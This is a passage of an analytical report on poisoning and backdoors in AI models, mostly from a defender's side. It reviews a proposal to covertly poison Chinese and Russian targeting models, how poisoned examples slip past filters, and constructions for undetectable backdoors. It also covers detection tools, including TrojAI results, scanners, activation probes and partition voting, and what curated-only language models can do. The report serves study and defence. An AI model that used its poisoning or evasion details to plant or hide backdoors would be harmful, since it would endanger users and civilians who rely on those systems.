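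A small dataset is also easier to defend. At ten seconds per image, one reviewer can look at all 6,626 radar images in under 19 hours, and a second reviewer can repeat the work independently. This would catch crude label flipping, but not alterations too subtle for people to see.

### What restricting access achieves

Hershkovitz lists a wide range of possible attackers. Closing the data affects them very differently:

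| Possible attacker | Motive, according to Hershkovitz | Probable effect of closing the data |
|---|---|---|
| States and their proxies | Military or political advantage | They need an insider, a supplier or a sensor they can deceive |
| Insiders | Grievance, coercion or recruitment | Little, since they already have access |
| Criminals | Fraud | It excludes those who can't buy or steal access |
| Commercial competitors | Damage to a rival | They may still share a contractor or data vendor with the victim |
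| Protesters and hobbyists | Politics, curiosity | It excludes most of them |

The motives are plausible, but the memorandum offers little evidence that most of these groups have poisoned anything. It says investigators have traced several incidents to state-aligned contractors, but supports this mainly with research on how attacks work. One of its examples of states working with criminals, NotPetya, was destructive malware, not a poisoning attack. Its real-world cases also include a 2018 attack on a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, but this was a research study.

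Restricted access makes poisoning slower and riskier for the attackers who remain. A spy inside a laboratory takes years to place, may lose access after one mistake, and can go to prison, whereas an outsider who has bought expired web domains can abandon them without consequence. The attacker usually can't practise on a public copy of the model. If the developer logs every change to the data, investigators who find a poisoned example can trace it to an account.

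Secrecy also means that fewer people can find problems in the data. Volunteers correct Wikipedia within minutes, and outside researchers discovered many of the weaknesses in public datasets. Few people read a classified archive, and most of them have other work to do, so an organisation that closes its data has to pay for the scrutiny that an open dataset may attract for free.

### A proposal to poison adversaries' closed data

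At least one American military lawyer thinks that a determined state can poison such data. In his June 2025 article for the Lieber Institute, Major Conti proposed that the United States covertly poison the models that China and Russia use for reconnaissance and targeting. A Chinese drone with a poisoned model, for example, might fail to recognise American vehicles.

Conti thought recruiting an engineer who already works on the adversary's AI would be the surest method, but also the hardest and most dangerous. Alternatively, agents could reach a foreign laboratory, a university, a military contractor or a store of training data. He favoured small distortions that accumulate slowly and backdoors that activate only under specific conditions.

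Conti's legal basis is Title 50 of the United States Code, which covers covert action (activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government acknowledging its role). The president has to approve such an operation in a formal finding, and the government has to notify Congress. Conti argues that intelligence agencies could lead the work with technical help from the Defense Department, and he cites the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound as a precedent. He would start in peacetime to prepare for a possible war.

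The law of armed conflict doesn't formally apply in peacetime, but Conti would follow its principles anyway. Planners would poison only military systems, weigh the risk to civilians and require a concrete military advantage. These principles address how to conduct an operation responsibly but don't settle whether it would be lawful under other international rules, since authority under American law binds only the American government.

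Conti himself acknowledges that poisoning may fail, because adversaries check their data and monitor their models. They could also retaliate, and he considers the United States particularly exposed. If a poisoned weapon killed civilians, its owner could blame Washington, and the practice might reduce trust in AI everywhere. He still argues that protecting American troops justifies the risk if lawyers and commanders supervise the work closely.

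The danger to civilians deserves more weight than Conti gives it. He wants triggers that function only in clearly defined military situations, but an attacker who can't test the finished model can't confirm that they do. A drone that no longer recognises an American truck might ignore it, or it might classify a civilian vehicle as a target instead. Conti expects that adversaries may keep using damaged systems that are still destructive. If they do, poisoning could make a weapon less discriminating without taking it out of service.

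The article is an opinion piece and doesn't represent the Army's position. Conti says that delivery by human agents "is not hypothetical", but he describes no operation that has succeeded. His evidence is that over 90% of Chinese doctoral students in AI who come to the United States stay there. Those who stay are not inside Chinese military laboratories, so the figure is little help in judging how easily an agent could get into one.

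## Whether poisoned data or a poisoned model can be detected

A defender who suspects poisoning can look for it before training, limit its effect during training, or search the finished model for a backdoor. A check's usefulness depends largely on how much the defender has to know about the attack in advance and how often the check raises a false alarm.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash shows whether a file has changed, and a digital signature also shows who vouched for it. The signer combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. If an intruder changes one label among 10,000, the check fails, even if the defender knows nothing about the attack. False alarms should be rare in a closed archive, where nobody has an innocent reason to alter files.

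Official agencies recommend signing training data, but false data can have a valid signature. Suppose a plant's data historian signs each day's records at midnight. Checking the signature would reveal attack readings inserted the following week, but not those inserted at noon, before the records are signed. Signing each reading inside the gauge would make both detectable. It would not have stopped the attacker in the water-tank experiment, who had reprogrammed the gauge and could have signed the false readings too.

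Signing records individually also doesn't show whether any have been deleted. The plant can detect a deletion by including the previous record's hash in each new record, because the hash in the record after the gap won't match the record before it.

### Filters and source weights

Outlier filters remove examples that differ markedly from the rest. The developer can use them without knowing the trigger, but has to guess how the poisoned examples will look unusual. *Token by Token, Compromised* (2026) reports how often ready-made text scanners flagged prompts containing triggers for image-generating models. A gibberish scanner flagged 70% of the prompts in which a lookalike character replaced an ordinary letter. Triggers made of inserted words nearly always escaped detection. Two scanners built to detect malicious instructions flagged almost none of the prompts, because a trigger need not look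 like an instruction.

False alarms matter less in a web corpus than elsewhere, because the developer can delete every flagged document without checking it. Suppose 250 of 10 billion documents are poisoned, and a filter catches 99% of them but also flags 0.1% of the clean documents. It flags about 10 million documents, of which only about 248 are poisoned, so nobody could find the attack by reading them. Deleting all 10 million removes about 0.1% of the corpus and leaves two or three poisoned documents. A filter that catches only half the poisoned documents is much less useful, because the attacker can compensate by planting twice as many.

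Losing examples to an outlier filter does more harm in a small closed dataset than in a large one. If the dataset has 20 images of a new missile launcher among thousands of images of trucks, the launcher images are outliers, and the filter may delete them even though the army needs them most.

Duplicate filters stop an attacker who pastes the same text everywhere, but an attacker can vary everything except the trigger. A developer who searches for odd phrases that recur on unrelated sites might find a rare string, but would miss the ordinary-text triggers that worked best on Hu and colleagues' agents, because legitimate pages contain the same wording.

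Source weighting limits how much any one website can contribute. If a developer accepts ten documents per site, an attacker who wants to plant 250 needs 25 sites instead of one. The limit does little against a spammer who leaves single comments on thousands of other people's sites. Weighting can also help the attacker if the developer gives extra weight to scarce text, as Tilde did with Latvian.

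### Voting among separately trained models

Filters can fail without anyone noticing. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence for classifiers with a mathematical guarantee that holds however cleverly the attacker designs the poison. It has three steps:

1. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each part.
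3. All k models vote on every new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An added example falls into one part, so it can corrupt only one model. Suppose 100 models look at a vehicle, and 70 vote "truck" while 30 vote "launcher". Each model the attacker turns takes a vote from "truck" and gives it to "launcher", which cuts the lead of 40 by two. After 19 such changes the vote is 51 to 49. After 20 it is tied, and a fixed rule picks the winner. The answer can therefore tolerate about 20 poisoned parts:

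tolerated parts ≈ (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2

The developer doesn't need to know which parts are poisoned. The guarantee is weaker if the attacker alters existing examples instead of adding new ones. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a version in which the hash depends on the example and its label, so an altered example can move to another part and affect both parts. The vote above would then tolerate about ten alterations. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger alone doesn't fool models trained on clean data.

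The defence needs a lot of data. In the worst case, 250 poisoned examples fall into 250 different parts and change the votes of 250 models. Even if all the models would otherwise agree, the developer needs at least 500 parts, because 250 changed votes out of 500 produce a tie. Splitting 10,000 labelled images that way leaves at most 20 per model on average. Models trained on so few images are unlikely to be accurate, and even less likely to be unanimous.

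The number of poisoned images a model can be guaranteed to withstand depends on the task. On a standard set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee that at least half of the test answers would stay the same even if an attacker inserted more than 500 images. On a set of small colour photographs, the same guarantee held for only nine. The digits allow a stronger guarantee because a model can learn to recognise them from few examples, so the developer can divide the training data into many more parts.

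A better algorithm might not help much. According to the conjecture, if an accurate model needs at least n clean examples, the number of poisoned examples that a dataset of N can tolerate is at most roughly proportional to N/n, and voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit. Suppose that a usable model needs 100 of the 6,626 radar images from the previous section. The developer could split the images into 66 parts, which would tolerate at most about 33 poisoned images, but one dishonest labeller could label 20 times as many.

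Provenance records could improve those odds. If the developer puts all of one labeller's images into the same part, that labeller can corrupt only one vote, whether they falsify ten images or 600. The developer would have to know who labelled each image and prevent one person from using several accounts.

Voting is much less practical for general language models. Five hundred models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the web, would be far weaker than one trained on all of it, and the operator would have to run all 500 to produce each answer.

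### What the TrojAI programme found

A buyer who receives a finished model can't filter or divide its training data. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme for such buyers in 2020, using "Trojan" to mean a backdoor. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes competitions in which research teams submitted detection programs and NIST ran them, with no human help, on models hidden from the teams.

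The testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The smallest had a few layers and the largest had 9 billion parameters. Teams didn't know the triggers in the hidden models, but they received practice models of the same general type, labelled clean or poisoned. They got 1,000 practice models in the first round, but only one clean and one poisoned model in some later rounds. A real buyer would rarely have a poisoned model made by the attacker it faces.

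The teams mainly used two methods. Weight analysis computes statistics from a model's parameters and looks for patterns that distinguish poisoned models from clean ones. Trigger inversion starts with a wrong answer and searches for a small change that pushes many different inputs towards it. For example, a model is suspect if a tiny patch makes it classify almost any sign as a speed-limit sign.

A detection program can adjust each pixel of an image slightly and see whether the wrong answer becomes more likely. Words can't be adjusted slightly, and trying every phrase quickly becomes impractical as phrases get longer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, which would take 29 days to test at 1,000 a second. Three-token phrases would take about 4,000 years. Programs for text therefore need shortcuts, such as searching through the numbers that represent words inside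 the model.

The competition scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen poisoned model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table gives the best reported result for trigger inversion and the results of one team's weight analysis, where the report lists them:

| Task of the models | Models in the test set | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
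|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Simulated navigation, July 2023 | 238 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Android malware detection, November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detection of hacked computers' network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

Reese and colleagues say false positives were a major issue throughout the programme. An AUC doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which depends on the score at which the detector rejects a model. If the scores of clean and poisoned models follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.93 that catches 90% of poisoned models also rejects about 21% of clean ones. With an AUC of 0.99 it rejects about 2% of clean models, and with an AUC of 0.71 about 69%.

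Even a false-positive rate of 21% would cause trouble for a defence ministry that screened many models. If ten of 1,000 models were poisoned, the detector would catch nine and wrongly flag about 208 clean ones. The ministry could use the detector to decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would not be enough reason to discard a model.

Some false alarms reveal real faults. A clean model may learn a shortcut, such as recognising cows by the grass behind them, and a patch of grass might then work much like a planted trigger. The programme calls such a weakness a "natural Trojan". An army would want to know about it because an enemy could exploit it, but finding one would not be evidence that anyone had tampered with the data.

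### Why the perfect scores on language models mislead

In their summary, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say traditional detection methods are obsolete for them. Yet four teams scored 1.00 in the first language-model round, though the test set had only 12 models and the backdoors were unusually easy to find. One trigger, the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", appeared so often in the fine-tuning data that the poisoned model completed it when given "mercury". The testers later switched to subtler backdoors that make the model answer correctly and then drift into an advertisement for an invented product.

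The backdoors in that round also had to work more than 95% of the time. In a follow-up, the testers took the four detectors that had scored 1.00 and ran them on 12 language models with less reliable backdoors. The detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. Even the strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' agents worked in only about half of single tries, well below the 95% threshold. An attacker who can try many times may prefer such a backdoor if it is harder to detect.

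The same comparison was more encouraging on smaller question-answering models, where most detectors scored only slightly lower on the weaker backdoors, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. Weak backdoors are therefore not always harder to find, but a detector's perfect score on strong ones is little evidence of how well it will find weak ones.

Detectors built for images often failed on text until their designers did substantial extra work. Weight analysis was less accurate on larger models, where a small change is harder to find among more parameters. It worked better when the testers had made the suspect model by fine-tuning a known public one, because a detector could compare the two. A military buyer could therefore ask its supplier for the original model, although the comparison would not reveal a backdoor already present in the original.

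A buyer who finds a backdoor may not be able to repair the model. In its last year the programme scored each repair by multiplying the share of the backdoor's success it removed by the share of the model's ordinary ability it preserved. The best repairs of image classifiers scored over 0.9, but the best score on a late-2024 leaderboard for language models was 0.52. Complete removal is still unsolved, according to Reese and colleagues, and a defender can't be certain that a repaired model is clean.

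### Microsoft's scanner for language models

Trigger in the Haystack, a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2026, also relies on a model's tendency to memorise the poisoned examples in its training data. It has a suspect model generate text freely, in the hope that some of those examples will appear. It then looks for recurring strings and ranks them as possible triggers by their effect on the model's output and on its attention, the mechanism that determines which words influence one another. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger beforehand.

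*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and the backdoors produced a fixed output. In a harder test, the scanner recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that wrote insecure code.

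Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13. A buyer who planned to reject models on the scanner's evidence would want to see it run on hundreds of clean ones first. The scanner is more useful than a bare suspicion score because it proposes a specific trigger, which staff can test by putting it into a prompt.

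The method may miss triggers that vary or depend on context. It may also miss a backdoor if its designer trained the model to ignore phrases close to the trigger. Clean training alone had a similar effect on Souly and colleagues' models.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's starting assumption on a different kind of backdoor, triggered by users who sounded obsessed with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the poisoned model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The paper's own method, which uses the model's internal activity, ranked this text second, between two meaningless strings of numbers. An investigator who read the top few texts would have found a faint clue to the backdoor but not its trigger.

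### Looking at a model's internal activity

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of these numbers to estimate whether a backdoor is active. Probes can check each request while the model is in service. Unlike a scan of the model before purchase, a probe has nothing to detect until a request contains the backdoor's trigger.

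TrojAI's testers trained probes on language models whose triggers they already knew, and the best probe for each backdoor had an average AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came straight after the trigger in training, but only 0.865 when it came at a random point later in the text. The signal usually reached nearly full strength by the fourth layer, so a monitor could raise an alarm before the model had written anything.

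Probes that don't depend on the trigger would be more useful in practice than those that do, because a defender who knows the trigger could block it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites an experiment on models with deliberately planted backdoors. Researchers trained probes on general pairs of contrasting examples that contained no trigger, and the probes reached an AUC above 0.99. They may not do as well on a different family of models, or on a backdoor that an attacker has trained to evade a known probe.

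Even a good probe needs a very low rate of false alarms. If a military assistant handled a million requests a day and the probe checked them all, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. Staff could keep up with the alarms only if the system used the probe just for risky actions, such as sending a file or changing a record.

In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria tried to identify which parts of a model's activity belong to a backdoor. They studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given known triggers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, including prompts that asked for translations. But the features that responded to the trigger did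 not always control the switch, and suppressing certain other features stopped it. A defender who finds the features that respond to a trigger may therefore still have to find others to disable the backdoor.

### What "undetectable" means

Better tools may not close all of these gaps. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that someone who trains a classifier can plant an undetectable backdoor, meaning that no program running in a feasible amount of time can tell the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. The proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions, such as that nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature.

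Their first construction works with any model and defeats a tester who can only submit inputs and read the answers. The malicious trainer adds a part that checks every input for a valid signature, which the attacker can hide in tiny changes to the input's numbers. The model behaves normally on inputs without a valid signature. To set off the backdoor, a tester would have to produce a valid signature without the secret key, which is infeasible under the assumption. Someone who could look inside the model might notice the part that checks signatures.

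The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has the parameters and the training data. It applies only to certain kinds of model, in which training starts from random numbers. The malicious trainer uses the prescribed algorithm and data but replaces the random numbers with specially chosen ones that look just as random and contain the backdoor.

Vetting data does not protect against this attack, because the data is sound. A ministry that assembled a perfect dataset but hired an untrustworthy contractor to train the model could still receive a model with a backdoor. The ministry could supply the random numbers itself and repeat some of the training to confirm that the contractor used them, although this would be very expensive for a large model.

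An outsider who edits web pages has much less power. The outsider doesn't choose the random numbers or add a signature-checking part, and has to rely on the developer's own training to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that this dependence prevents an attacker from reproducing the cryptographic secrecy of Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors. The argument can be put in three steps:

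1. An attacker who uses only labelled examples succeeds only if training can learn from them which inputs count as triggers.
2. A defender with the same number of similar labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.
3. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it is also too hard for the poisoned model to learn, so the backdoor doesn't work.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the secret was a complicated random key.

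The proof helps a defender less than its title may suggest. It assumes that the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, which normally means after an incident or a lucky test. It covers working out the full rule for what triggers the backdoor, but does not cover detecting that a backdoor exists. It also leaves out attacks that craft the training inputs around a secret, as some clean-label attacks might. Its main use would be in recovery, where an army that had recorded enough triggering inputs from the first failures could learn to recognise new ones before the enemy used them.

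### Testing behaviour and checking answers

Many buyers can test a model only by asking it questions, which won't reveal a backdoor unless a question happens to contain the trigger. For example, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small model agrees with a user's wrong suggestion about a capital city only after the words "Quartz ledger".

If one in a million of the prompts that testers might write contains the trigger, testers who try 10,000 prompts have about a 1% chance of seeing the backdoor. Standard benchmarks also missed the backdoors in Hu and colleagues' agents. Testers improve their chances by imitating the inputs an enemy could supply, such as forged messages or captured documents, because a trigger is likely to appear in them.

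Standard tests may miss even poison that has no trigger, which should be easier to find because it affects ordinary answers. In a study published in Nature Medicine in January 2025, Daniel Alber and colleagues replaced as little as 0.001% of a model's training tokens with false medical claims, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks. In one experiment, they used a language model to write 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation for about $5. The articles supplied one million of 100 billion training tokens and raised the amount of harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%.

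Multiple-choice exams are a poor test for this kind of poisoning because a model can choose the right answer from a list and still give dangerous advice in free text. Human reviewers can catch such errors, but they can't check every answer a hospital's system produces.

Alber and colleagues therefore checked the models' answers against a vetted biomedical knowledge graph, which records relations such as which drug treats which disease. Software picked out the medical claims in each answer and flagged any that had no match in the graph as possible misinformation. The check needed no information about the poison, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score of 85.7% implies that roughly one in five flags was a false alarm.

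This use of vetted data differs from the one Swanson proposed. The hospital can keep an internet-trained model and use a small, carefully checked collection to limit the damage from whatever the model learned, without training anything on that collection. The approach suits clinics in particular because clinical researchers often reuse pretrained models shared by others, as *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* points out. The hospital has to keep the collection up to date, or the check will flag correct advice based on recent findings.

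A power company could check proposed settings against its equipment manuals in the same way. The task is harder for an intelligence service, which can compare a report with a list of known ships and weapons but has no knowledge base of what an adversary intends to do. The method also wouldn't flag an answer that omits a warning, since every remaining claim might be true.

### DARPA's tests of battlefield systems

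Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, says demonstrations of attacks on AI have mostly taken place in laboratories, where researchers fully control the data and have access to the model's inner workings. The results may not show how well an attack would work in a real military operation.

The agency's current programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), is meant to find out. It will set up a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to expose their weaknesses. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* describes the targets as autonomous air and ground systems that the military could field within one to three years. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence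 (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) lists data poisoning, physical patches that fool a sensor, and model theft among the attacks of concern.

*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, February 2026) reported a $3.9 million contract for BAE Systems to develop tools and techniques for SABER. Public descriptions of SABER give its aims but no detection or false-alarm rates. TrojAI's contestants had to say whether a model contained a backdoor, whereas SABER's red team will have to find out whether a complete system, including its sensors and the computers that run the model, can fail under attack.

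A successful red-team attack would show that a system is vulnerable to poisoning, but not whether someone had already poisoned it. The programme also leaves out the models that are hardest to inspect. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says that foundation models and language models are out of scope because the programme focuses on discriminative AI, meaning models that classify what they observe. The red team would test a drone's target recogniser, but not the chatbot that helped write the mistaken report about the Chinese ship.

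## How capable a language model trained without the open web can be

Because tests can miss a backdoor, a buyer may prefer a model that never learned from the open web, but it is unclear how much ability such a model would lose. Khlaaf and colleagues wanted policymakers to find out whether anyone could build military foundation models without commercial sources. No armed force seems to have published such an experiment, but several research groups have trained language models with little or no general web text, mostly to avoid copyright disputes.

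### How much text a model needs

Souly and colleagues used a ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 13 billion parameters needs 260 billion tokens, and one with 70 billion needs 1.4 trillion.

Some curated collections are already that large. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) combines public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. Filtering and deduplication reduced it from about 7.6 terabytes to 1.8, or about 460 billion tokens at the four bytes per token that the paper's figures imply. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) offers a ready-to-train selection of 580 billion tokens, mostly government and legal documents. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages,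 with large amounts of administrative records, scientific papers, and old books and newspapers. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained the model talkie only on English text from before 1931.

Dividing each corpus by 20 gives the largest model that it could support by the yardstick:

| Training text | Tokens | Largest model at 20 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| talkie's pre-1931 text | 260 billion | 13 billion parameters |
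| Common Pile, after filtering | 460 billion | 23 billion |
| KL3M selection | 580 billion | 29 billion |
| Common Corpus | 2 trillion | 100 billion |
| Training sets of recent large-developer models | 14–36 trillion | 700–1,800 billion |

The curated collections are less adequate than they look in the table, because developers now train models on far more tokens than the yardstick requires. They do this because extra training improves small models, which cost little to run. According to Langlais and colleagues, the developers of Qwen 3 trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on 36 trillion tokens, 3,000 times what the yardstick requires. Langlais and colleagues consider their own 2 trillion tokens enough only for small models.

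Some of the curated text is also of limited use. Patents make up 36% of the filtered Common Pile, and their wording is repetitive and unlike ordinary prose. Kandpal and colleagues therefore used only a quarter of the patents and of three other sources. That left roughly 315 billion distinct tokens, which they repeated to reach a trillion.

Old books pose a different problem because software has to transcribe them from scans. Levine and colleagues found that, with the same computing power, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions achieved only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%. An army training a model on decades of scanned documents would probably face the same loss.

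Commissioning new text to replace the web would be very expensive. Kandpal and colleagues cite an estimate that paying the people who wrote existing pretraining data, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars. However, the supply of openly licensed text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile, a collection of such text, dates from 2020 or later. Meanwhile, web text is becoming harder to use. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that websites' terms of service restrict crawling of 45% of C4, a widely used web corpus.

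### Comma and its web-trained rivals

To test the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model called Comma, with 7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens. They compared it with five models that had the same number of parameters and the same amount of training, but that had learned from unlicensed text. They also included Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens. The table gives some of the scores, in percent:

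| Test | What it asks for | Comma | Llama 1 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam answers in many subjects | 42.4 | 34.8 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answers to hard school science questions | 52.8 | 44.5 | 57.2 |
| HellaSwag | The likeliest continuation of an everyday scene | 62.6 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | Solutions to everyday physical problems | 70.8 | 77.2 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | Short working programs, ten tries each | 36.5 | 19.9 | 94.5 |
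| Average of all 11 tests | | 54.7 | 53.4 | 71.3 |

Comma came first on five of the 11 tests when compared with all five of its equally trained rivals. The paper reports that it beat them on over half of the tests, which is true only if the comparison is limited to the three rivals in the paper's main chart. Comma's average was only 0.2 points above the best rival's, so the fairest description is a tie.

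Kandpal and colleagues also trained a version on 2 trillion tokens by going through the same data twice, which repeated some sources up to 16 times. It averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 7B at 55.8 and a DeepSeek model at 58.8. The researchers think a mixture designed for the longer run would have done better.

These rival models date from 2023 and 2024. Kandpal and colleagues warn that comparing Comma with the newer Qwen3 is unreliable, because Qwen3 had 36 times as much training. The warning is fair for anyone judging the quality of the data. But a defence ministry choosing a model can use Qwen3 or something better, so the 16.6-point gap is a better estimate of the performance it would lose by refusing web text.

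Comma seems to trail Qwen3 for two reasons. On HellaSwag, Llama 1 nearly equals Qwen3 despite its far shorter training, while Comma trails both by about 14 points, so Comma's weakness there must come largely from the kind of text it learned from. On exam questions and programming, Comma beats Llama 1 but is far behind Qwen3. The more likely causes of that pattern are the amount of training and other improvements in how developers build models, since a shortage of web pages can't explain it. More licensed text might close some of the gap on exam questions and programming, if developers can find enough of it.

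*Anchored Decoding* (2026) introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter successor to the 7-billion-parameter Comma. Its first stage of training used 156 billion tokens from the Common Pile. In its makers' tests, it did better than other models of its size trained on openly licensed data, but worse than Comma and the models the paper considers a copyright risk. TinyComma is evidence that other people can build on the Common Pile, but it doesn't raise the known limit of what a model trained without the open web can do.

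### Experiments that change only the data

Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of the data with the effects of everything else their developers did differently. Kandpal and colleagues largely avoided this problem by training identical 1.7-billion-parameter models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different dataset. They averaged each model's scores on seven tests of knowledge and common sense.

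The model trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered web corpus, scored 43.7. Comma's mixture scored 40.8, almost the same as the 40.9 for OSCAR, a lightly filtered web corpus. Common Corpus scored 37.6 and KL3M 36.2. Each model was trained on the same number of tokens, so KL3M's low score reflects its narrow range of subjects rather than its size.

The gap between the models trained on FineWeb and on Comma's mixture varied by benchmark. They tied on science questions at 38.0. The FineWeb model led on HellaSwag, 48.2 to 39.9, and on PIQA, 73.4 to 65.8. Kandpal and colleagues cite research that links HellaSwag scores to personal blogs, tutorials, and text about hobbies and sports, which the Common Pile mostly lacks. The model trained on Comma's mixture was slightly ahead on MMLU, 29.5 to 29.1, but this lead means little because both scores are close to the 25 expected from guessing on four-option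 questions.

Levine and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a larger scale. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's list of models, they trained a twin of talkie on FineWeb, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation. The twin did better on average. Talkie performed similarly on core language understanding and on tasks with numbers, but it was clearly weaker on factual knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved that gap.

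The models trained on pre-1931 text were worst at programming. Given a few examples of Python programs, they sometimes wrote a correct new one, but the correct programs were all single lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, and it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Performance improved slowly with model size.

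Talkie was trained on text that is old as well as offline, so its results overstate what a modern vetted model would lose without the open web. Current army manuals and engineering textbooks could supply most of the knowledge it lacks. Talkie is more useful as evidence that a model can learn to handle English and numbers from 260 billion tokens without any web pages.

### Small models and flattering tests

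Langlais and colleagues trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on Common Corpus and reported that they performed about as well as other models of their size. The claim holds for grammar. On a multilingual test of picking the grammatical sentence from a pair, the larger model scored 0.797 and Google's Gemma 3 1B scored 0.799.

The results are less encouraging on the other two tests, which measure common sense in several languages. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 0.5. Langlais and colleagues' larger model scored 0.526 and 0.541, while Gemma scored 0.594 and 0.593. The web-trained OLMo 1B did no better, at 0.517 and 0.518. These tests are too hard for models this small, so the scores reveal little about the effect of training data.

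Even less is known about what the KL3M models can do. ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-1.7b Model*, a summary page for a model from early 2024, gives only perplexity scores, which are 2.00 on legal text and 18.25 on Wikipedia. These correspond to average token probabilities of about 50% and 5%. A model trained on statutes and court papers should predict such papers well, since they repeat many set phrases. ALEA Institute's *kl3m-003-3.7b Model* gives the same scores for a model with more than twice as many parameters and a different design, so somebody probably copied them from one page to the other. The institute recommends both models mainly as a base for further training. A later model on its list has only half a billion parameters.

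Computing power is not the main obstacle at this size. The institute's predecessor trained the smaller KL3M model in about two months on one machine with eight graphics processors. Langlais and colleagues used 23,040 processor-hours for their larger model. If each processor-hour cost $3, that training would cost about $69,000, which a group of utilities could easily afford.

### What copyright checks leave in

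The people who built these collections checked whether they were allowed to use the text, and made only limited checks of anything else. The results therefore show how much a smaller and narrower supply of text reduces a model's capability, but not how capable, or how much safer, a model would be if it were trained on data vetted for security.

Comma illustrates the difference. Its training mixture contained a great deal of text that strangers can write:

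| Source | Share of Comma's main training mixture |
|---|---|
| StackExchange questions and answers | 13.5% |
| Public computer code | 13.0% |
| Wikis | 10.0% |
| Web pages with Creative Commons licences | 8.7% |
| Discussions on GitHub, a site for sharing code | 6.1% |
| Ubuntu chat logs | 0.8% |

Together these come to 52%. Kandpal and colleagues repeated most of them six times because they considered the text good. A poisoned answer on StackExchange that got through the filters would have been repeated too, so an attacker might need only about 42 such answers to supply 250 poisoned examples. The licence does not protect against this, though repeats may teach a model less than distinct documents would.

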